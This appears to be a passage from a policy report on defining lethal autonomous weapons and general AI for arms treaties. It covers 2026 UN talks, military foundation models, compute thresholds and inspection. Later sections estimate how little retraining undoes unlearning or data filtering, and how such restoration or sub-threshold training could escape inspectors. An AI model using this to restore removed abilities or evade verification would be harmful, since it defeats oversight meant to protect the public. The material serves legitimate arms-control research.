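|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No, the directive exempts mines | Yes | No, it is ordnance | No, it does not learn |
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No, its crew can stop it |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Probably not, it is a munition | No, it seeks only radars |
| Targeting software | No | No | No | No |

A land mine kills whoever steps on it, without human control, and often nobody can switch it off from a distance. It arguably has four of the five traits in China's definition but falls outside it because it cannot learn.

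### Broad definitions and weak rules

The American definition covers many American weapons, but the Pentagon directive does not ban them; it calls for testing and human judgement. The United States told the UN that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and some homing missiles can select and engage targets, and that armies have used such weapons for decades "without legal controversy". It concluded that existing law already sets the necessary limits.

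China took the opposite approach, supporting a ban but proposing a definition that few weapons could meet. Russia proposed a narrow definition and wanted no new rules either. It said that states should not treat their existing highly automated weapons as a special category, and the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* reports that Russia wants each state to decide how to exercise human oversight. All three governments would have kept the weapons they had. The Red Cross, which has no army, was the only one of the four to combine a broad definition with a call for binding rules.

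The Chinese armed forces had earlier used a much broader definition. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, a 2011 military text described an autonomous weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. That definition did not require the weapon to learn or to kill indiscriminately. China may have changed its thinking by 2018, when it gave the UN the five traits, but the narrower definition was also more convenient for a state that supported a ban.

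Western governments have done this too. Taddeo and Blanchard report that Britain defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent". They thought AI lacked this ability and was very unlikely to gain it. The campaign group Article 36 pointed out that Britain could therefore say it had no plans to acquire autonomous weapons while continuing to develop weapons with more autonomy. France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that "do not currently exist".

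The words "without human intervention" leave another gap. The State of Palestine warned the UN that a single press of a button after activation might take a weapon outside the definition, even if the person pressing it gave no thought to the target. It said some manufacturers already advertise weapons that need only minimal human input. It proposed disregarding any "nominal human input" that adds no information to the decision to attack, and several states agreed.

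This would close the gap in theory, but an inspector would have to find out what an operator knew and considered in the seconds before pressing the button. That is even harder than establishing a bomber's mission, because the operator and the button look the same whatever the operator was thinking.

### The text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report with an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries accepted the text.

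The drafters had changed one phrase late in the talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the same expert group, used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the old wording covered only components that a weapon needs to work. On that reading, a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, the station arguably could be, because the two operate together. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed.

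The point matters for networks in which one sensor spots a possible target, a computer elsewhere analyses it and any of several weapons fires. The machines that make up the weapon might change from one attack to the next. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had judged that the earlier draft would not cover software that helps people choose targets. The new text probably doesn't cover it either if a person makes the decision, but it might if the software passed its choices directly to a weapon.

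The word "select" is also open to dispute. An operator typically specifies a kind of target, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the weapon finds individual targets of that kind. Sari points out that if choosing the category is part of selection, selection is never fully automatic. A government could use that reading to argue that the text does not cover its weapons. If selection means only finding individual targets, the text covers the Harpy and many older weapons.

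The phrase about loss of life is also open to dispute. Some states told the UN that a weapon's lethality depends on how an army uses it, not on its design. The owner of a Harpy could argue that it targets radars rather than people, although an attack could kill the radar's crew.

### The review conference of November 2026

China had told the UN that defining autonomous weapons was the key to controlling them. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the September text a sufficient basis for starting treaty negotiations, though it thought the report understated the progress. The member states met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiations.

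States at a UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough.

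*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night's argument over the draft's wording from the viewpoint of an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

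The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more guarded and spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

States probably found the September definition easier to accept because no duty followed from it. Unlike the Soviets in the Backfire dispute, nobody in Geneva stood to lose a weapon, and states could put off deciding what "select" and "operating together" mean. If a binding agreement ever gives those words consequences, governments will probably revisit their meaning.

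### Training compute in European and American law

A developer could try to keep training compute just below a legal threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, as Nvidia did with link speed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It counts fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

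Such behaviour would be much harder to detect than Nvidia's. Customers need to know a chip's specifications, so anyone could compare the A800's 400 GB/s with the limit of 600. AI companies seldom publish their training compute. Even if one did, a total just under the threshold would not prove that the company was avoiding the law, because it might have run short of money or found a more efficient method. Internal records would be better evidence, as would an unusual cluster of models just below a threshold.

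The incentive to stay under the EU's threshold is also weaker. Nvidia could lose sales in China by exceeding the chip limits, but a developer that crosses the EU's threshold only takes on extra duties, which the Commission could not enforce until August 2026.

In California, the open dispute was over whether compute was the right measure at all. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the new law, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

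## Military foundation models that work across several domains

Until recently, an army that wanted to find ships in satellite photographs and translate intercepted messages needed two unrelated programs. One foundation model can now do both, and the American and Chinese armed forces are buying or testing such models. A treaty that permitted narrow AI would have to classify either each job or the model that does them all.

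Military officers use "domain" to mean land, sea, air, space or cyberspace, while AI researchers use it to mean a kind of data or task. Definitions of general AI rely on the researchers' meaning. A program that steers both trucks and drones works in two military domains, but a researcher might say it has only one skill.

### How one model comes to do several jobs

PReD, a Chinese research model for radar and radio signals, is unusually well documented. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PReD*, describe six tasks: detecting a signal, measuring it, recognising how it carries information, recognising its protocol, identifying the individual transmitter, and advising on how to resist jamming. One of the researchers works at China's National University of Defense Technology. The model works in four steps:

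1. Software draws each signal as four pictures, such as a graph of its strength at each frequency.
2. An image encoder, a network already trained on ordinary pictures, turns these into lists of numbers.
3. A small network called a projector converts the numbers into the form a language model uses for words.
4. Qwen3-8B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes in the result along with a written question and writes an answer.

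The language model writes its answer one token at a time. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens, the probability of a whole answer is

p(answer | input) = p(y₁ | input) × p(y₂ | input, y₁) × p(y₃ | input, y₁, y₂) × …

The formula is the same whether the answer is a pulse width in microseconds or a paragraph of advice, so the researchers could teach one network all six tasks with about 1.3 million example questions and answers. Nothing in the network's design restricts it to radio signals.

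Adapting the general model to signals work took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train it originally, and ran on sixteen A100 chips. The model saw at most about 27 billion tokens during adaptation, assuming every training example had the maximum length. By the usual estimate, that took 6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (2.7 × 10¹⁰), or about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the version with eight billion parameters.

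Han and colleagues also tested whether the model had to stay general. In the last stage of training, they trained one version on signals mixed with ordinary pictures and questions, and a second on signals alone. The signals-only version did slightly better on the six signal tasks, averaging 73.1 against 71.9, but scored only 35.9 on general tests of picture understanding, against 65.4 for the mixed version. A treaty could therefore have required the narrower version without reducing military performance on these tasks.

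The second version may have lost less general ability than it appears from its score. Two of the six general tests use yes-or-no questions, and on one of them it scored 0.7 out of 100, where guessing would score about 50, probably because it had stopped answering in the expected way. Without those two tests, the gap shrinks from 29 points to 15, and a little retraining might close some of the remaining gap.

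The "decision-making" in PReD is also more modest than the term implies, because the model writes advice about jamming but doesn't operate a radio. The paper scores this advice by how closely its wording matches reference answers, which doesn't show whether following it would defeat a jammer.

Other models use one network for several sensors without using language. *Radio-FM* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model, trained on 15 collections of radar and communications signals, achieved the best results so far on 13 of 15 tests. The model did especially well when it had few examples of a new task, which would matter to an armed force that had recorded an enemy's new radar only a few times. *EMind* (2025) describes a similar network that can also separate overlapping signals and remove noise.

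Satellite images need different handling depending on the sensor. Synthetic aperture radar builds pictures from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) warns that a model trained only on photographs may mistake a radar shadow for an ordinary one, or fail to recognise that the image came from radar. A seller's claim that a model accepts radar images is therefore little evidence of how well it interprets them. To handle the differences between sensors, *RingMoE* (2025) trains one model on photographs, images at several wavelengths and radar data, with separate components for each sensor.

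### One model or a platform of many

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is a platform that combines separate systems, data streams and intelligence reports for commanders, although it looks like a single multi-domain AI. The software company Palantir supplies it. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that its users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 after the United States began Operation Epic Fury against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but he did not say how many of those targets the software had found.

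Maven is used for a growing range of jobs. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

A platform can do many jobs even if every program in it is narrow. One program might find vehicles in photographs, another might forecast fuel use, and a person might combine their results. If the owner removes the vehicle finder, the fuel forecast still works. A single model like PReD uses the same parameters for every task, so its owner can't simply remove one task.

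Adding a language model makes the platform harder to classify, because it then contains a general model even if most of its parts are narrow. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven, where it helped analyse intelligence and rank possible targets. A language model can take a request in plain English, choose which of the narrow programs to run and combine their results.

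A treaty that classified each model separately would permit a platform made up of fifty narrow programs, whatever they could do together. Classifying whole platforms instead might mean treating any large headquarters network as general AI. The model-by-model rule is probably easier to apply, as long as inspectors can find out whether any of the programs is a general language model.

### Systems in use, on trial and on offer

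GenAI.mil is the most widely used of the military systems. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from Stanley, of more than two million users in one week. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had already described the platform as "used by 3 million" people, the size of the department's whole workforce.

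Much of the documented use is for office work, though users have also built about 100,000 agents to help with their jobs. The underlying models are the same general ones that companies sell to civilians. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said they had replaced "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. He plans to put the general models on secret and top-secret networks too.

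Cost, however, may favor narrow models. Stanley said the department lacks computing capacity and should choose models of "the right size and scope and shape" for each job. A small model that does one thing well is cheaper to run than a huge one, so a treaty favoring narrow AI would sometimes match what armed forces already want.

Thunderforge, an American war-planning project, was still experimental when officials described it in 2025. Scale AI leads the work, with Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril, under a contract that Defense One (2025) reported that March. The project was meant to combine language models with simulations to help commands in the Pacific and Europe develop campaigns and allocate resources. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, Indo-Pacific Command tested some functions in a tabletop exercise that June. Several AI agents criticised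 a war plan, each from the viewpoint of a different military domain. The system had yet to be connected to the Pentagon's databases and simulators.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on planning. It tested twenty ordinary general models on the first step of American joint planning, in which a staff reads the situation and defines the problem. Experts working with Scale AI wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents. They also wrote 1,257 requirements for a good brief. Another AI model graded the models' briefs and agreed with the majority of four trained planners on 78 percent of a sample.

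The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 percent for facts stated in one document, 49 percent for conclusions that combined several, and 33 percent for judgements the model had to infer. Most failures were omissions. In one crisis, the United States was protecting Cuban civilians while secretly preparing plans for regime change, and a good brief had to distinguish between them.

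It is hard to tell from these scores whether the models are ready for real planning, because no human staff wrote briefs for comparison. Scale AI also sells planning software, though these results do little to promote it. The test does show that general models can attempt military planning without special training. A content filter cut off nine of the briefs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the briefs it completed, the model scored about as well as Claude Opus 5, so it still had the planning ability that the filter hid.

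Scout AI, an American start-up, sells Fury, a model that turns camera images and written orders into driving or flying instructions for vehicles. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes a demonstration in which Fury coordinated a ground vehicle and several drones from a plain-language order, without a script or human intervention. A buyer cannot infer from one successful demonstration how often the system would fail.

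Fury is advertised for twice as many domains as the demonstration covered. GovConWire describes it as meant for fleets "spanning air, land, sea and space". Scout AI's *Our Mission* says defence robots need "human-level intelligence". In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said that the office's mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Companies and officials now gain by making their AI sound more general than it is, an incentive that a treaty restricting general AI would reverse.

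*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes two military language models that developers in rival countries built on the same civilian model, Meta's Llama. Chinese military researchers built ChatBIT to analyse open sources and simplify military communication. The American company Scale AI built Defense Llama, which answers questions about military doctrine and the laws of war.

Later Chinese projects often use DeepSeek. In August 2025 a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) requested a single DeepSeek-based system for translation, extracting information, answering questions, writing documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images. In another procurement document, the PLA requested a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Both requests appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced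 U.S. Compute*, which favours such limits.

The requests are good evidence of what Chinese officers want but weak evidence that they have it. However, several defence companies have won PLA contracts for AI tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. In March 2026 the Chinese company DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the autonomous agent OpenClaw. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* lists the PLA among DataExa's customers, but this doesn't mean the PLA has bought MilClaw.

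The August request would be hard to classify under a treaty that distinguishes narrow from general AI, because one general model would perform or coordinate six functions that each sound narrow.

### The EU's military exclusion and what a treaty would need

The EU AI Act doesn't cover any of these systems when armed forces are their only users, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU lawmakers had little choice but to exclude such systems.

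The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian use, the Act still applies. Google therefore keeps its duties for the Gemini models it sells in Europe, regardless of how the Pentagon uses its own copy. But a model that a defence ministry trained for itself and never released would fall entirely outside the Act.

An exclusion like this can work in a law about product safety, but it would ruin a treaty restricting general AI. Each government could move its most capable model into the defence ministry, and its rivals would have to assume it had. Stanley has rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". A treaty could meet that objection only if it bound both sides' armed forces.

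The treaty would therefore have to name military models explicitly. It would also have to classify the model rather than the application, for the same reason as with GPT-6.2's protein design. Otherwise the Pentagon could describe a Gemini-based tool for checking supply forms as narrow, and do the same for thousands of others. The drawback of this rule is that even the harmless tools would count as general AI.

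A treaty needs a separate rule for models adapted from existing ones. PReD, which was adapted from Qwen3, counts as 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP if a treaty includes only the adaptation, but about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it also includes Qwen3's original training. The first figure is below every limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and the second is above the level at which the draft prohibits new training. Since the draft lets people keep using existing models, an armed force could repeat the adaptation of Qwen3 without needing approval.

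Inspection would be the hardest part to negotiate. Mazol said the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and wants Congress to fund government-owned ones under a programme called AI Arsenal. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors seeing the training data, but no defence ministry would willingly show a rival its intelligence photographs. The parties would have to find a way to check the size and purpose of a training run without seeing the classified data, or accept a limit on training with such data.

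### Five systems, from a ship recogniser to a planner that writes software

Suppose a navy builds five systems, each broader than the one before. The compute figures are invented but plausible:

1. **A ship recogniser** finds ships in satellite photographs and names their class. Training takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
2. **A multi-sensor recogniser** does the same with photographs, radar images and radio signals. It takes 5 × 10²² FLOP.
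3. **A weapon allocator** adds one ability to the second system, assigning the navy's missiles to the ships it finds. It takes 6 × 10²² FLOP.
4. **A campaign planner** reads orders and intelligence reports and drafts plans for land, sea and air forces. The navy adapts an existing general language model that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and uses another 2 × 10²¹ to do so.
5. **A tool-writing planner** is the same model as the fourth, with permission to write and run its own programs.

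The table applies the definitions already discussed, except for the EU's military exclusion. Its first row uses the usual definition of narrow AI as competent at one task or a small family of tasks.

| Definition | Ship recogniser | Multi-sensor recogniser | Weapon allocator | Campaign planner | Tool-writing planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small family of tasks | Narrow | Narrow | Arguable | General | General |
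| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose | General-purpose | General-purpose |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | AGI only if it matches people in all ten abilities | The same |
| Aguirre's three properties | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI if people direct each step | Possibly AGI |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | No rule | Regulated | Regulated | Prohibited | Prohibited |
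| Scher and colleagues | No approval needed | Approval needed | Approval needed | No approval needed | No approval needed |

Adding sensors makes the second system more useful but hardly more general, because its one task is still to identify and locate ships. It needs approval under the MIRI draft only because it is bigger.

The third system is harder to classify, because recognising ships and assigning missiles are different skills. But assigning missiles can be arithmetic simple enough for a spreadsheet. Suppose the navy has three missiles, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, and finds two enemy ships that it values at 10 and 6. If it fires two missiles at the first ship and one at the second, the expected value of the ships left afloat is 10 × 0.5² + 6 × 0.5 = 5.5. Firing one at the first and two at the second leaves 6.5, and firing all three at the first leaves 7.25.

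Real allocation is messier, and an Air Force experiment on AI for battle management restricted the available weapons and closed some air bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025). Even so, a government could reasonably call the whole system an anti-ship warfare program, and therefore narrow. It may be the most dangerous of the first three, but the danger comes from the missiles. If the system sent its choices straight to a launcher, the UN's new description of autonomous weapons would probably fit it better than any definition of general AI.

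Most of the capability-based definitions classify the fourth system, the campaign planner, differently from the first three. Campaign planning requires an understanding of law, geography, politics and supply, though it sounds like one task. A planner in the Cuban crisis, for example, had to consider how a Security Council veto affected the case for intervention, while a ship recogniser can be excellent without any knowledge of the United Nations. Even a navy that trained a planner from scratch would probably end up with a fairly general model.

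The last two systems show the same flaw in the MIRI draft as GPT-6.2 did. The navy would need American and Chinese approval to train its multi-sensor recogniser, but not to adapt the far more capable planner, because the general model behind the planner already exists and the adaptation is small.

Real projects may not keep the systems separate. The Department of War's Agent Network project aims to use AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which would combine the work of the campaign planner and the weapon allocator.

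The planner and its tool-writing version have identical parameters, so every rule about the model or its training applies equally to both. Only Aguirre's definition might separate them, because the tool-writing version can act with less supervision. That version can also acquire skills that nobody gave it. With suitable photographs and the 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, it could train a new ship recogniser in about five hours.

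## Where weapons and AI models differ as things to define

The navy's tool-writing planner can do more than its ordinary campaign planner only because its owner lets it write and run programs, and no bomber gains abilities that way. This and other differences could make arms treaties a poor guide to AI, and most of them make general AI harder to define and monitor than heavy bombers were. One difference makes the task easier, because inspectors could run a model, whereas no American could fly the Backfire.

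### Kilometres and tasks

A bomber with a given load, flown in a given way, has one range. The CIA and the Air Force disagreed about the Backfire's range because they lacked the facts, and the true figure eventually became known. Generality has no unit like the kilometre. An assessor could count the tasks a model performs, but the count depends on how the assessor divides them. One assessor might count chess as a single task, while another might count openings, middle games and endgames as three. Two governments could agree on every test result and still disagree about how general the model was.

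The best reply is that "heavy bomber" had no natural unit either. Range can be measured in kilometers, but the United States and the Soviet Union still had to decide how much range made a bomber heavy and whether a one-way flight counted. They set the 600 km range threshold for cruise missiles by bargaining, and governments could also bargain over a fixed set of AI tests and a pass mark.

This reply is largely right, because a treaty needs a measure the parties agree on more than it needs an accurate one. But a range limit applies to any aircraft, even one not yet designed, while a set of tests covers only the skills people thought to test.

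### Copies and chips

American analysts counted new Backfires from satellite photographs closely enough for a senator to worry about one or two extra aircraft a year. Nobody could count copies of an AI model that way, because a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Disarmament is also harder to prove. The United States could show the Soviets photographs of a dismantled missile-defence site, but a government could not use photographs to prove that it had deleted its last copy of a model.

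An AI treaty could count chips instead, since training and running a large model both require them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 leading chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it is better to track chips from the factory than to search for secret buildings, partly because several modest data centres may be able to train one model together.

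Chip counts work fairly well for enforcing a rule against training large new models, but they are much less useful for stopping a government that already has a prohibited model from running a few copies.

### Changing a model after inspection

Turning one of SALT II's exempted tankers back into a bomber would have taken time and workshops, but an AI model's capabilities can change in an afternoon, with no outward sign, through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.

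The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit further training, but its definition of the methods used to create advanced models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. They acknowledge that newer models already perform better when given more computation while running, and that this could weaken an agreement based on training.

However, tools and extra computation help some models much more than others. A chess program given more computing time only gets better at chess, and a weather model connected to the internet still only forecasts the weather. The navy's planner can exploit new tools because it can already read, reason and write programs. The problem therefore mainly concerns models that are already fairly general. Further training is more worrying, because it can restore abilities that a developer has deliberately removed.

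### Running the model

American pilots could have determined the Backfire's range in a day if they had been able to fly one until its tanks were nearly empty. An inspector with access to an AI model could run it thousands of times, an advantage that American negotiators lacked during SALT.

Scher and Thiergart describe three problems with such tests. The inspector has to be sure that the model on the test machine is the one its owner uses. Both sides have to protect their secrets, since the owner doesn't want to reveal the model and the inspector may not want to reveal the questions. A secure area on the chip that runs only code both sides have approved could help with these first two problems, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government. Finally, the tests have to measure what matters, and they say the science of testing models is still in its early stages.

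The last problem is the most serious for a treaty about breadth. A model that passes a law exam can do at least that much law, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the inspector may have asked in the wrong way. The signals-only version of PReD, for example, probably failed a yes-or-no test because it had stopped answering in the expected format. To show that a model is narrow, an inspector would have to accept failures like that one as evidence that the model lacks the ability, in every subject outside its declared job.

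### Training a narrow model from scratch

A government that wanted to comply might not be able to build a strong narrow model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested this with artificial tasks in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). Each input was a string of 68 zeros and ones, and the first four digits specified which task to perform on the rest. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular group of four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. In the combined task, it had to do the same for the 16 digits in all four groups together.

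None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone had learned it after two billion examples. When training also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, usually within 200 million examples.

The likely reason is that the simple tasks supply intermediate steps. Suppose the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones. A network that has learned the simple tasks can label them odd, even, odd, even. Two odd groups make an even total, so the answer is "even" (there are ten ones). A network that sees only the combined task has to find the pattern across 16 digits at once.

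Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. The experiment shows that narrow training can fail, but not how often it fails on useful tasks.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It describes models trained only on large sets of examples in competitive programming and mathematics, with no general training. They trailed fully trained models by only 8 to 20 percent. On one programming test, a model with seven billion parameters solved 42.9 percent of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 56.0 percent for its fully trained counterpart. Brief pretraining on less than a thousandth of the usual data raised the score to 50.2 percent.

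Narrow training therefore seems workable where developers have huge numbers of good examples. They have more of these for programming and protein structures than for naval campaigns, for which few plans exist and hardly any have been tried. If a larger general model generated the examples, as often happens, someone had to build that general model first.

### Cutting a general model down

The alternative is to start with a general model and remove what the treaty forbids. Michaud and colleagues tried pruning, or deleting parts of a network that matter little for the chosen task. In small toy networks that had learned two unrelated skills, they deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one skill. They could often still recover some of the other skill, because the same neurons served both. Extra training that penalised unnecessary connections solved this problem in these networks.

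Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise in the programming language Python. This took less data than training an equally good small model from scratch. But after some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the skill was spread through the whole network. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so they didn't show that the smaller models were narrow.

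*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes the method closest to what a treaty would need, which makes a general model forget everything outside one chosen field. But after further training on only 400 ordinary examples, about 40 percent of attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. They instead filtered medical text out of the data token by token before training. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

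Other researchers have tried to build removal into training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model on Wikipedia so that what it learned from biology articles went into a small set of parameters, which they then set to zero. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting it. Both teams then measured how much retraining it took to match an unfiltered model's predictions in the removed subject:

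| Experiment | How the researchers removed the subject | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| | Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Confining biology to removable parameters | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion parameters | Filtering | 0.10 million |
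| | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The two experiments differ in subject, data and method, so the token counts are comparable only within each one. In both, the effects of intervening during training were harder to undo than those of unlearning afterwards. But retraining on 2.09 million tokens undid even the best result for medicine. This takes about 6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶), or 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the amount that would need approval under the MIRI draft.

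Glarou and Jaggi's measure may overstate the recovery. Even after longer retraining, the suppressed model did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. Resistance also grew with size: their largest model had about nine times as many parameters as their smallest and needed about five times as much retraining. If that trend continued to a trillion parameters, restoring the subject would take about 390 million tokens and 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, still below the draft's lower threshold of 10²². A thousandfold extrapolation is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect that larger models would solve the problem.

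Specialised models have the same weakness. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at tasks involving those proteins and hardly affected other tasks. Retraining restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even for the largest model, provided the relevant data was available. They also estimate that reversing the filtering in an earlier language model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost less than $100. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that even removing information completely doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

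Most of these experiments removed one subject from a broader model. A language model without medical knowledge is still general. A treaty would need nearly the reverse, a model with knowledge of one subject and little else.

That reversal may help a treaty when a model is trained to be narrow from the start. A weather model trained only on weather data has no knowledge of law to restore. Making it general would be close to training a new general model, which takes far more compute than restoring one missing subject. Such a model should therefore stay narrow much more reliably than a general model that has had subjects removed.

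Another approach deliberately makes removal reversible. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language to one model. The owner can turn each module on or off for different users. In tests with about half a million tokens of retraining, switched-off abilities came back less readily than after ordinary unlearning, though Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with more data or compute. This could be very useful to a company that wants to offer some abilities only to trusted customers. It would reassure a rival government much less, because the owner can switch the modules back on.

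### What inspectors could see and what they could infer

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could see a developer's code, data, and finished model, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also monitor the chips with cameras and power meters, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched the owner's description.

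| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open about breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power use | How much training was possible | What the model learned |
| Training code | The network's size and the training method | Whether the same method produced a narrow or a general model |
| Training data | Which subjects the model studied | What it picked up from stray passages |
| Checkpoints | When tested abilities appeared | What later training could add |
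| Test results | Tasks the model can do | Abilities that the tests missed |

Training data is probably the best evidence of breadth, especially for a model trained from scratch. A model trained only on air pressures and temperatures can't draft contracts. Large collections of text are harder to judge. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents containing occasional scraps of French, and that researchers could still get basic French out of it.

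Inspectors would also need to know that the owner hadn't trained something else on the side. Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for how a data centre spends its chip-hours and showing that too few remain for a prohibited run. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100 chips running all year at half their rated speed. It has 8.76 million chip-hours, each worth about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP:

| Undeclared activity | Chip-hours needed | Share of the year's total |
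|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 560,000 | 6.4% |
| Training run of 10²² FLOP | 5,600 | 0.06% |
| Restoring the largest protein model's lost abilities | Up to 20 | 0.0002% |

Inspectors who could account for 95 percent of the chip-hours could rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would almost certainly not notice if someone used 20 chip-hours to restore a missing ability.

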